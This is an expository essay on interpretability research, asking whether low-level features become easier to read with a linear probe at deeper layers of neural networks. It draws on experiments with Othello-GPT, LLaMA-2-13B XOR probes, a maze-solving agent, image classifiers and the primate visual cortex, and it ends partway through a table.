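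A network can benefit from cleaner features even when a linear probe reads them perfectly. Hänni and colleagues give the example of two features on a square, "the first coordinate is positive" and "the second coordinate is positive". A linear probe classifies both without error, but no single MLP layer makes their AND linearly separable, because some points lie arbitrarily close to the boundary and the layer would have to respond infinitely steeply there. If a gap separates the inputs where a feature is present from those where it is absent, and the feature's values vary little within each group, two neurons are enough to make the AND linearly separable. Training may therefore favor widening a feature's margin before another layer uses it.

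Whether trained language models correct errors this way is much less certain. The best direct evidence Hänni and colleagues cite is Heimersheim and Mendel's finding of plateaus around the activations of GPT-2 small, where small changes to an activation vector barely affect the output. Hänni and colleagues rightly call this evidence weak, since a small change could also have little effect because no later layer uses that direction. Training may also lead to solutions that leave errors in place. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network on Universal AND with too few neurons for the exact solution, and it learned a dense circuit that used fewer neurons but made more errors.

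### Refining an estimate of what?

Error correction restores a value the network has already computed, whereas iterative estimation would make that value more accurate. The test by Greff and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, showed only that features converged on the network's own later values.

In 2018 Jastrzebski and colleagues, in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, put the idea in terms of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Let x be the stream before a block, F what the block adds, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to x, with the later layers held fixed. For a small F,

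loss(x + F) ≈ loss(x) + F · g

A block therefore reduces the loss if F points against the gradient. If every block does this, the stream moves step by step towards a better final prediction. Jastrzebski and colleagues reported that early blocks in their image networks mostly learned new representations, while later ones refined existing features. This test measures improvement in the final output, so it also leaves open whether later layers improve the readout of a known low-level property.

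If a direction w represents wheels, the equation implies that writing along w changes the loss, to first order, by an amount proportional to w · g. This is zero if no later layer's use of w affects the output, so training can push a layer to correct the wheel feature only while some later layer still uses it. Once the car detector has fired and no later layer uses the wheel feature, reusing its direction for other information may lower the loss. This argument suggests that consolidation is most likely between the first computation of a feature and its last use.

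### Dilution as the stream grows

Later layers can also make a feature less prominent without changing it. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model, the length of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer over most of the network's depth. After 40 layers of this growth, the stream is about 5.8 times as long (1.045^40), so a feature written once at a fixed size falls to about 17% of its initial share of the stream's length.

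The growth in the stream's length seems to come from the weights. The attention matrices that write to the stream get larger at about the same rate, and in part of the network so do the MLP outputs for random inputs of constant size. One proposed reason is that each sublayer receives only a normalised copy of the stream, which makes it harder to cancel an old feature exactly than to outweigh it by writing new ones at greater strength. In some EleutherAI models, however, the length falls over part of the depth, and in GPT-2 XL the length at the start-of-text token follows a different curve.

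A falling share doesn't by itself make a feature harder for a probe to read. If the feature's signal is 5.8 times smaller after normalisation, a probe can use weights 5.8 times larger. Dilution lowers linear information only if the later writes add noise along the feature's direction that the probe can't predict from the rest of the stream.

To see how much this matters, suppose the stream has 1,600 dimensions and a length of 1 when the feature is written, the feature adds 0.1 along its direction, and everything else is random. Random content of length 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√1600 = 0.025 along any one direction, so the separation d' is 4. Forty layers later, the result depends on where the added content lies:

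| Later writes | d' | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (probe at the layer of the write) | 4.0 | 98% |
| Amplify the whole stream 5.8 times | 4.0 | 98% |
| Random, but within 400 of the 1,600 dimensions | at least 3.5 | at least 96% |
| Random in all dimensions | 0.7 | 63% |

In the third row, the probe ignores the 400 noisy dimensions and loses only the part of the feature that lies in them. In the last row, it cannot avoid the noise. The real case is probably between these two. In GPT-2 XL, the stream would grow far less than it does if sublayer outputs were uncorrelated with it, so the outputs must point partly along what is already there. That part of the output could strengthen old features, but it could also enlarge a component that is the same for every input, which would affect neither the noise nor the features.

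Dilution has practical effects even when the linear information survives. A later layer needs larger weights to use the diluted feature, and a layer that rewrites the feature at greater strength may help the network without adding any information about it. Dilution can also mislead experimenters. If the fitting method penalises large weights, a probe may score worse at later layers only because the feature's values have become small. Rescaling the activations and choosing the penalty separately for each layer reduces this problem.

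### What comes free

Some information becomes linearly readable even though the network has no evident use for it. XOR is a good test because, as the earlier truth table showed, a linear readout can compute it from a, b and a AND b. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer of random weights can supply the AND. The readout for a chosen pair of features adds the outputs of all neurons whose weights from the two features have the same sign, and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If only one feature is active, the two groups of neurons respond equally on average, so the result is near 0. If both are active, their effects reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the result is positive. After rescaling, this readout gives the AND with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d.

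They suggest that this might explain a surprising experiment from 2024. A researcher took about 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. The statements varied in speaker, whether they contained "not", and whether they were true. The researcher trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, at the full stop that ended each statement. A probe could read the XOR of speaker and negation with perfect or near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements, although this XOR has no obvious use to the model. Other arbitrary pairs of features, such as whether a text ended in "banana" or "shed" and whether the word before that was "true" or "false", gave the same result.

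The XORs were less prominent than the properties they combine. Negation and speaker appeared along the first and third directions of greatest variance in the activations, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth direction on.

#### Random networks as a check

If random layers produce XORs, a network without any learned computation should have them too. The same researcher tested this by shuffling the weights within each parameter matrix of LLaMA-2-13B, which keeps their sizes but destroys what the model learned. Speaker and negation were still readable, because the word "Alice" still had the same starting vector wherever it occurred. Their XOR was not readable, since the probe scored no higher than 75%, which a linear probe can reach without computing an AND.

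In another test, artificial vectors with entries of +1 and −1 went through ten random ReLU layers with residual connections. Probes could read XORs of the features when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when each feature occupied a single entry.

These results are compatible with the theorem but limit what one can infer from it. Under the theorem, a suitable readout exists if the layer is wide enough and other conditions hold. The experiment tests whether a probe can find that readout from about 2,400 training examples in a stream of 5,120 dimensions, where the two features may contribute only a small part of each neuron's input. Many copies of a feature make that part larger, which may be why redundancy helped.

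Attempts to repeat the finding in other models had mixed results. In one model, probes for the speaker and the sentiment of product reviews each scored above 90%, but probes for the XOR of the two scored at most 75% at any layer tried. The person who ran this test called it preliminary. In Pythia-70M, XOR probes beat 75% only at the last layer and at one training checkpoint. So readable XORs are not a general property of language models, at least not at the strength found in LLaMA-2-13B.

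#### Side effect or useful computation?

Readers of the experiment offered several explanations. One is that features interfere with each other while the network computes them. Suppose several attention heads help to write both a and b. They have limited attention to distribute, so the vector they write for a changes slightly when b is also present. The stream then contains

a·v + b·w + (a AND b)·δ

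where v and w are the main directions and δ is the small change. If δ points partly outside the plane of v and w, a probe can read the AND from it and hence the XOR. This would fit the low prominence of XORs, and also their absence after shuffling if the shuffled heads no longer moved the relevant words. The researcher's own preferred explanation was that the trained model computes many useful features, each slightly correlated with some combination of a and b, and that a probe adds up these weak signals.

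In other explanations, the XORs are useful. The XOR of a feature with "not" could help a model interpret negated statements. Early layers also run before it is clear which combinations later layers will need, so it may be useful to compute many of them even if only a few are used. Whether XORs are accidental or useful, one would expect them to be weaker than basic features, either because they are by-products or because training devotes fewer resources to less useful features. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

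### The baseline for a claim of consolidation

A random layer's approximate AND can also make ordinary low-level features easier to read. In an earlier example, interference equal to a XOR b affected the readout of a feature z, and a neuron computing a AND b was enough to remove it. Because a random layer can approximate that AND, the probe for z may improve even though training has done nothing to improve z. Alain and Bengio found that probes improved with depth in an untrained digit classifier, so improvement without training can happen in practice.

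Researchers should therefore first compare a rising probe curve with the curve from the same network with shuffled weights, using the same inputs, probe and sample size. Training accounts for at most the difference between the two rises, which is four points if probe accuracy climbs from 80% to 90% in the trained network and from 80% to 86% in the shuffled one. The two curves must start at similar accuracies, because the same gain is harder to achieve near 100%.

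The XORs in LLaMA-2-13B would pass this test easily, despite having no known use. A second comparison should therefore use arbitrary combinations of features in the trained network that are about as common as the low-level feature and about as readable at the first layer. If these improve as much with depth, the rise may only be a by-product of everything else the network computes. If the low-level feature improves more, the extra rise has a cause specific to that feature, though the cause could still be a higher-level feature that correlates with it.

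A peak in the readability curve may just reflect clean-up, in which a feature becomes harder to read linearly at one layer and recovers at the next. Later layers have consolidated the feature only if it becomes easier to read than it was just after the network first computed it, on a measure that rescaling the residual stream can't change.

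## Small networks whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features a large language model computes or knows which ones it needs for a given answer. With a small network trained on artificial data, the experimenter can choose the features in advance and decide which ones the task requires.

### Image properties that a task does or doesn't need

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images in which they controlled colour, shape and texture separately. Each image in their main dataset shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. Each image in a second dataset shows a large letter (the shape) built from small copies of another letter (the texture). They trained two image networks, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, which has no residual connections, to classify one property while the others varied independently.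 They then fitted linear probes for every property and compared the scores with those from untrained copies of the networks.

Even in the untrained networks, probes read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. In the letter images, they read shape and texture with over 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% from the top of ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Accuracy fell through AlexNet's remaining layers. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed these layers to between 29 and 95 units each, so the fall may partly reflect their small size.

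Training made the property that the task required more readable than in the untrained network, unless the probe was already perfect there, and this property stayed highly readable at every probed layer. Training made the other properties less readable, though still well above chance, and in AlexNet their readability kept falling from layer to layer. Later layers therefore don't make every simple property they receive easier to read. This fits the earlier argument that training can push a layer to correct a feature only while some later layer still uses it.

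Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which an unneeded property was correlated with the needed one. In one setting, half of all triangles were red and the rest had other colours. The unneeded property was generally no easier to read than in an untrained network until the match between the two properties reached 90%, when it became slightly easier. The probes were fitted on images without the correlation, so a colour probe could not score well by detecting shape. This rules out version B, in which a probe for a low-level feature improves by using other features that tend to occur with it.

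When two properties each predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Before training, colour was also the easiest of the three to read and texture the hardest. At two of the three probed layers in AlexNet, shape was harder to read after training than before, even though shape alone was enough to solve the task.

Hermann and Lampinen trained five-layer networks on 32-bit strings. One half of each string contained a simple feature that a linear readout could extract, and the other half contained an XOR. At the last hidden layer, linear probes could read a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, even when its half of the string was unrelated to the label. A linear probe on the input would read any bit perfectly, so the bits had become harder to read linearly with depth. Probes could read the XOR reliably only when the network was using it,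 and probes with a hidden layer did little better.

These experiments test only part of the consolidation account. The property the network needed was also its output, so both accounts predict that it will be readable by the end. The other properties weren't useful to the network at any layer. A direct test requires a feature that the network uses partway through to compute something else, and probes at earlier layers as well as the last few.

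### Prominence without better accuracy

A feature can explain more of the variance in a network's activations without becoming easier to classify. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on 32 input bits to output two features separately. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. They measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained by fitting a regression that predicts the activations from the feature, whereas a probe predicts the feature from the activations.

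Even before training, a probe could read the easy feature from that layer with at least 98% accuracy. The share of the variance this feature explained kept growing long after the network had learned to output it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. After training, the network had perfect accuracy on both features, but the easy one explained far more of the variance.

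This growth took place during training and at a single layer, so it isn't evidence that features become easier to read with depth. A feature's size is also a poor measure of its importance. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer on either feature, without changing its answer on the other, by adding a vector to the activations, and the hard feature needed a much smaller vector. *Representation biases* (2025) accepts that the prominent easy features affect behaviour, but warns that other features may be hard to detect unless the researcher already knows what to look for.

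Lampinen and colleagues compared the final pooling layer with the last hidden layer in image networks trained to identify colour, shape and texture together. In networks without residual connections, colour explained the most variance at the pooling layer, and its lead was smaller at the last hidden layer. In ResNets, shape explained the most variance, and its lead also shrank. The task required all three properties, so a shrinking share of variance doesn't mean that the network was discarding the property.

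### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello provides the missing example of a feature that a network uses to compute something else. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A player therefore has to know the state of the squares to know which moves are legal.

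Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from only the list of squares played so far. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the board to predict moves. They changed the activations until a probe reported a different state for one square, and repeated the edit at each later layer. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. The network therefore computes legal moves from the state of the squares, so the state of a square is a lower-level feature than the legality of a move.

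#### Accuracy at each layer

Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer did well, so Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was non-linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same network but labelled each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes read the board almost perfectly. The table gives accuracy in per cent after each layer, with Li and colleagues' results converted from error rates.

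| Layer | Linear, mine/yours/empty (Nanda and colleagues) | Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Non-linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Linear, black/white/empty, untrained network (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 72.9 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 72.4 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 71.7 |
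| 6 | 99.4 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 71.5 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 71.3 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 71.1 |

The two sets of labels differ by an XOR. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Linear probes score poorly on black and white, so the network doesn't make this XOR linearly readable, unlike the XORs that probes found in LLaMA-2-13B. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a linear readout of black and white can be explained by where each player placed discs, without considering flips.

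The mine/yours curve rises for seven layers, then drops by 0.1 points, which is too small to be meaningful. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same curve, from 90.8% after layer 1 to 99.5% after each of the last three layers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven kinds of language model trained on Othello, so the representation isn't limited to one architecture.

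The architecture alone doesn't seem to produce the rise. In the untrained network, the linear probe's score fell by about two points between the first layer and the last, though this control used the black/white labels. Nanda and colleagues also ran an untrained control, but its probe scored only 34% to 37%. Answering "empty" every time would score about 53%, so that control is hard to interpret.

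The non-linear probe's drop at layer 8 is larger, from 98.3% to 95.4%. The network probably still represents the board there, because the linear mine/yours probe scores 99.5%. Either the non-linear probe failed to combine this information with whose turn it was, or the turn itself had become harder to read. In a second network, which Li and colleagues trained on games by expert players, the non-linear probe's accuracy peaked earlier, at 90.6% in layer 4, and fell to 87.6% by layer 8. The depth at which a feature is most readable can therefore depend on the training data even when the architecture stays the same.

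#### What the first layer has already computed

Most of the later improvement is in identifying who owns each disc. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether someone has played there, which the first attention sublayer can determine from the earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues' probe for empty squares scored 76.8% before this sublayer and 98.9% after it. Since about 47% of squares are occupied on average, the total error of 9.1% after layer 1 implies that the probe misidentifies the owner of roughly one disc in six. After layer 7, this falls to fewer than one in a hundred.

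Flips make ownership difficult to determine. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that at layer 6, a mine/yours probe recovers 93% of the gap between a readout based on disc placement alone and perfect accuracy. Its figures imply that placement alone scores about 81%. Against that baseline, the 90.9% after layer 1 closes about half of the gap, and the 98.3% after layer 4 closes about nine-tenths. These fractions are rough because the studies used different probes and samples, but they suggest that the network starts computing flips in its first layer and takes several more to finish.

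The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect these flips. Its F1 score, which combines missed flips and false alarms, rose from 74.8 at the first of eight depths to 97.1 at the sixth, then fell to 96.3 at the last. Subtracting the probe's direction for a flipped disc changed the predicted moves as if the flip hadn't happened, with 0.49 errors per position compared with 1.69 without the edit. This feature may peak earlier because the network uses it mainly to work out the current board, but the decline is small and they didn't test that explanation.

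#### Which account fits the curve

If the network writes each square's state once and exactly (version A), the probe's accuracy should jump and then level off before the network computes legal moves. Under version B, accuracy should rise again as legal moves become readable, because whether a move is legal depends on who owns the discs in a line from that square. Under version C, accuracy should keep rising even without information about legal moves.

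The observed curve is an average over many squares and positions, so even without the single jump of version A, it could be hiding separate jumps for individual squares. Suppose each square's state is wrong until one particular layer computes it, and exact from then on. If the network computes 91% of squares in layer 1, another 4% in layer 2 and so on, the average rises as smoothly as in the table. Some squares are plausibly harder than others, since the owner of a disc can depend on a long series of flips. Li and colleagues found that non-linear probes of moderate size did worse on squares that had changed recently. To tell gradual improvement from many separate jumps, one would have to follow individual squares through the layers and check whether the probe's margin keeps growing after it first gets the answer right.

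Nanda and colleagues also applied the network's output matrix to each layer and found the first layer at which all the top predictions were legal moves. They compared it with the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right. From about move 30 onwards, the predictions were often all legal at an earlier layer than the one at which the probes got the whole board right. This remained true when the probes had to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

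The network's representation of the board therefore keeps improving after the network has, in effect, found the legal moves. Consolidation would produce this, but so would two circuits running in parallel. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough to predict them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that early layers use such a rule and later layers refine the result using the board representation. Editing that representation still changed the predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network was using it at that stage.

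They describe the overall pattern as iterative refinement and report that the probes at different layers point in similar directions. A stable direction makes version C more plausible, because a probe that relied on newly computed legal moves would probably have to change direction. But we can't infer from similar directions how well an early probe would score at a later layer. Version B could also still explain some of the rise, because they didn't remove the legal-move directions before probing.

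One example from Li and colleagues comes closer to showing a later layer correcting a square. They changed the owner of one disc after layer 5, at the last position only, and after layer 6 the probe's output returned to the original owner. When they repeated the edit at further layers, the change persisted. Layer 6 evidently used other information about the disc, perhaps from the unedited streams at earlier positions. Version C predicts this recovery, but the example doesn't prove that layer 6 makes such corrections in normal play. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers to change the predicted moves, and they name self-repair as one possible reason.

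#### What sparse autoencoders add

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained their own Othello-GPT and again found that linear probes became more accurate with depth. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and looked for features that predicted the state of particular squares. In layer 1, the most predictive features were mostly for corner and edge squares. In layers 2 and 4, they shifted towards the central squares, which change owner often. This fits the idea that the network computes the state of easy squares first, but it doesn't show whether the representation of any single square improves with depth.

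Du and colleagues also looked for features that indicate stable discs, which nobody can flip for the rest of the game. Their labels count an occupied square as stable if it is a corner, an edge square next to a stable disc, or an inner square surrounded by stable discs. This rule depends only on which squares are occupied, and the stream contains almost all of that information after the first attention sublayer. In one run, about 45 feature-square pairs passed their threshold in each of layers 2, 3 and 4, compared with eight in layer 1 and six in each of the last two layers.

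The decline could mean that the network stops representing stability once it has used it, or that the information spreads over several features that each fall below the threshold. A linear probe for stability at each layer would help distinguish these explanations. The features also varied between runs, and Du and colleagues caution that these features may detect corners and edges more than stability itself.

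### Where the cheese is

The clearest example of a feature acting as a switch comes from a network that steers a mouse through mazes. TurnTrout's *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* describes its training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the mouse for reaching a piece of cheese in the top-right part of the maze. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and it takes an image of the whole maze as input. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top right.

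TurnTrout's team studied a layer about halfway through. It has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that roughly follows the layout of the image. In 11 of these channels, the positive values visibly moved with the cheese. The team replaced the activations of these channels with activations from a different maze and measured how much the probabilities of the mouse's actions changed, averaged over 30 mazes:

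| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place in both mazes | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the 11 channels carried only the location of the cheese, the first number would be close to zero. It is smaller than the change for a different location, as expected, but only modestly, and TurnTrout found these averages weaker than he had expected from the hypothesis. An average over the whole maze can hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has to choose between two routes. In some mazes, moving the cheese in the replaced activations clearly redirected the mouse.

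More targeted edits had stronger effects. One channel normally has values of about 0.6 at the cheese. When the team set a single value in it to about 5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze, most reliably when that place was in the upper right. Replacing all the channel's other values with −0.2 made little difference, except that the real cheese attracted the mouse slightly less. So the position of a strong positive value mattered much more than the exact values elsewhere in the channel.

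The team also computed a vector, the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a given maze, and subtracted it from the activations while the mouse moved. At the square where the routes to the cheese and to the top right split, the median probability of choosing the cheese fell from 81% to 3%. Adding the vector had almost no effect, as one would expect if the feature works like a switch that the visible cheese has already turned on. The vector also worked in other mazes with cheese in the same place, but usually not in mazes with cheese far from that place.

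These results support the gating account's claim that later layers use a feature indicating where the cheese is. They don't test its claim that the network writes the feature once and doesn't change it afterwards. The edits show that information at the halfway layer is enough to influence the mouse, but a later layer could still make the location more precise before the network chooses an action. TurnTrout asked forecasters whether linear probes at the halfway layer would recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy. Even perfect accuracy at that layer wouldn't show whether the position becomes easier to read with depth. Testing that would require fitting the same probe before and after the halfway layer, using mazes with cheese in every region. The comparison would also have to account for the pooling steps between blocks, which shrink the grid and so change how precisely any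 channel can mark a location.

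## Probing image networks and the visual cortex

Linear probes also improve with depth in networks that classify photographs, at least when the probe predicts what the photograph shows. Alain and Bengio took a ResNet-50 that had already learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They fitted a probe for the class label after each of its 16 residual blocks and measured its error on held-out images:

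| Stage | Channels | Blocks | Error after the stage's first block | Error after its last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 3 | 94% | 88% |
| 2 | 512 | 4 | 87% | 76% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 6 | 77% | 51% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 3 | 41% | 31% |

Each probe had one input per channel, so part of the improvement could come from the larger probes in later stages. But 53 of the 63 points by which the error falls come within stages, where probe size stays the same. The error rises only once, by one point, between the second and third stages.

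The improvement doesn't depend on a residual stream. Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell almost as smoothly in Inception v3, an image classifier without one. Because its layers are so large, they gave each probe only 1,000 randomly chosen activations, a quarter of the smallest layer they probed and about 0.2% of the largest.

Adding layers doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Alain and Bengio also built a 128-layer digit classifier, which was too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed its first half. The network then learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

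### Why the class label is a special case

The network is trained to predict the class label with a linear classifier on top, so training directly favours a final layer from which the label can be read linearly. Alain and Bengio describe the label's readability at earlier layers as a by-product of this.

The label is also the highest-level feature in the circuit sense, because the network computes it from all the other features it uses. Both accounts therefore predict that a probe for the label will improve with depth. Under the gating account, edge detectors provide a little evidence that an image shows a car, wheel and window detectors provide more, and a car detector provides more still. The label becomes easier to read at each step even if the wheel feature never changes after the network first writes it.

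The falling error rates also don't show whether successive ResNet blocks refine the same features, as Greff and colleagues proposed, or compute new ones. Finding out would require probing for properties other than the label, which Alain and Bengio noted their method allows. Some properties, such as an object's position, would need a different readout, because the ResNet probes used each channel's average over the whole image, which is nearly the same wherever the object is.

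### Position, size and pose in the monkey brain

The strongest evidence that simpler properties also become easier to read comes from neuroscience. The ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas that supports object recognition in primates, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in later areas respond to larger regions of the visual field, and recognising an object requires tolerating changes in its position. Many neuroscientists therefore expected information about position and size to fade along the stream.

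Yamins (2017), in *Using Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Deep Neural Networks to Uncover Principles of Brain Representation*, describes an experiment he had published the year before with Hong, Majaj and DiCarlo, which contradicted this expectation. The team made 5,760 images of 64 objects from eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. They varied each object's position, size and pose, and placed it in front of an unrelated photograph. These properties varied little in 640 of the images, and the rest were split equally between medium and high variation.

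The team used electrode arrays to record from 296 sites in macaque V4 and IT. For each image, they counted the spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, and averaged the counts over 25 to 50 repetitions. They fitted linear readouts to these averages, much as one fits a probe to a layer. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of readout to the raw pixels and to a computer model of V1.

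The readouts predicted the object's category and identity and a long list of other properties:

- horizontal and vertical position
- width, height, perimeter and area in the image, and the object's size in three dimensions
- aspect ratio, and the length and angle of the object's longest axis
- rotation about each of three axes

IT gave more accurate readouts than V4 and the V1 model for every property on the list, including position. V4 did better than the V1 model for most of them.

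These scores depend on the sample of neurons as well as on the brain area. Yamins reports that accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of sites. A sample of about a hundred sites may also favour IT, because most IT neurons respond to a large part of the visual field. If each V4 neuron responds to only a small region, a sample that size would cover the field patchily. IT's advantage in the recordings therefore does not directly measure how much linearly readable information the whole area contains.

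#### The same pattern in a network

An artificial network avoids this problem because the experimenter can record every unit. The team trained a six-layer convolutional network to categorise photographs, then fitted linear readouts to each layer using the same test images. The network has no residual stream. Each layer filters its input, applies a threshold, pools neighbouring values and normalises the result.

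Readouts of position, three-dimensional size and rotation improved with each layer, as did those of every other property of interest that the team could measure. Position also became easier to read during training as the network got better at categorisation. This surprised the team, because a good classifier should give the same answer wherever the object is.

A related experiment tested how well each layer of a four-layer network predicted the recorded responses. Predictions of IT neurons improved up to the top layer, while predictions of V4 neurons peaked in the middle and then got worse. So later layers can lose some features of a middle stage even as position becomes easier to read.

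### Is position a low-level feature?

These results support the consolidation account only if the network has computed position before the readout improves. That is doubtful for cluttered photographs, because a network has to separate the object from its background before it can determine where the object is.

A simplified example shows why a linear readout of the pixels can fail. Suppose an image is a row of pixels p1, p2 and so on. All of them are 0 except the one where the object is, which is +1 if the object is bright and −1 if it is dark, with equal probability. Bright and dark objects cancel out on average, so no pixel has any correlation with position and the best linear readout has an R-squared of 0. If a layer then computes the absolute value of each pixel, using max(0, p) + max(0, −p), the position is

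1·|p1| + 2·|p2| + 3·|p3| + ...

and R-squared is 1. The pixels contained all the information about position from the start, but in this case the layer computes position for the first time and doesn't improve an existing feature. Real photographs are harder, because the background also contains bright and dark edges. If a network needs six layers to find the object, the readout can improve at every layer even though no layer refines a feature that an earlier one had finished.

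The team's own control experiment supports this objection. They showed simple gratings (striped patches) in varying positions and orientations, without the clutter, and the order reversed. The V1 model gave better readouts of position and orientation than either V4 or IT. A model has no neural noise, which could give it an advantage over recordings, but the same model did worse than IT on the cluttered images, so the difference between the two sets of images must matter. Yamins concludes that supposedly lower-level properties "are not that low-level" when objects and backgrounds are complex. For size, pose, perimeter and aspect ratio, the team found that early representations had practically no decoding power, so there was little for later stages to refine.

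Under the circuit definition, position is lower-level than category only if the network computes category from position, and nobody showed that it does. The network could instead compute both in parallel from the same edges and shapes. In the experiment, the two became readable together, which the team interpreted as the visual system working out all the properties of a scene at once.

#### Position may already be readable in V4

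The objection is weaker for the last step, from V4 to IT. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* reports that V4 represents an object's position along directions orthogonal to those for several features of the background. Human observers could also judge the position precisely, almost regardless of those features. If V4 has already separated position from the background, then the improvement in readout in IT comes after the first computation, as the consolidation account predicts. But the two experiments used different images, and V4 may not separate position equally well in both.

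One way a later stage could achieve such a gain is by making the position signal depend less on which object is present. Let p be −1 for an object on the left and +1 for one on the right, and let i be −1 or +1 for two different objects. Suppose that both vary independently and that an area represents position with the signal

h = p + c·p·i

The signal is equally strong for both objects when c is 0, but when c is 1 it is twice as strong as normal for one object and absent for the other. The best linear readout of p from h has an R-squared of 1/(1 + c²), and adding i as an input doesn't improve it. As c falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0, R-squared rises from 0.50 to 0.80 to 1.

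Identity can benefit in the same way if its signal depends on position. Category and position can therefore become easier to read together if an area represents them along separate directions, even though a category readout has to ignore position. In people, *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* found that V4 and the lateral occipital complex, a later object-selective region, supported a category readout that tolerated changes in location, but earlier areas did not. The amount of background clutter made no significant difference. This tolerance doesn't imply that the later areas had lost the object's location.

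The mechanism could also help explain why the six-layer network differed from those in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, where training usually made unneeded properties less readable. The coloured shapes in those experiments were easy to separate from the background. In cluttered photographs, a classifier has to find the object to recognise it, which may make its position readable too.

### Brightness, shape and orientation

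Properties that need little computation provide a fairer test. Overall brightness is the clearest case, since it is already a linear function of the pixels. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* found that neurons in successive visual areas carried less and less information about brightness, but more information for recognizing objects across different views.

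The loss isn't complete in every species and area. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* reports that monkey IT still represents overall luminance and an object's area and aspect ratio. IT therefore represents more than category, but this doesn't mean that luminance information increased on the way there.

Shape also seems to become less prominent in later regions of the human visual cortex. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* applied representational similarity analysis to three regions, from V1 to the front of the ventral temporal cortex. This method tests whether images with similar shapes or categories also produce similar brain responses. Across the regions, the match for shape fell from 18% to 10%, while the match for category rose from −6% to 40%. The match for shape can weaken when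 the signal for another property grows, even if a linear readout of shape would be just as accurate as before. The figures therefore measure how prominent shape is, which can differ from how readable it is, as the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues showed with easy and hard features.

With a simple stimulus, most of the improvement in decoding position from later visual areas disappears. When researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to decode a ball's position from people's brain activity, activity in all visual areas predicted its horizontal position about equally well. Predictions of its vertical position were slightly less accurate in later areas. Neurons in later areas respond to much larger regions of the visual field, but their combined activity still preserved the ball's position.

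#### Orientation across the ventral stream

Orientation is a good candidate for a low-level feature because V1 neurons respond selectively to it and later areas use oriented edges to build shapes. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, tested whether orientation information disappears in later areas. Two macaques viewed gratings that filled their field of view and were tilted at either 45° or 135°. Linear classifiers predicted the tilt from the fMRI activity in each area, including TEO and TE, which are both parts of IT. Guessing would score 50%.

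| Area | Monkey R | Monkey P |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| V2 | 60.0% | 67.5% |
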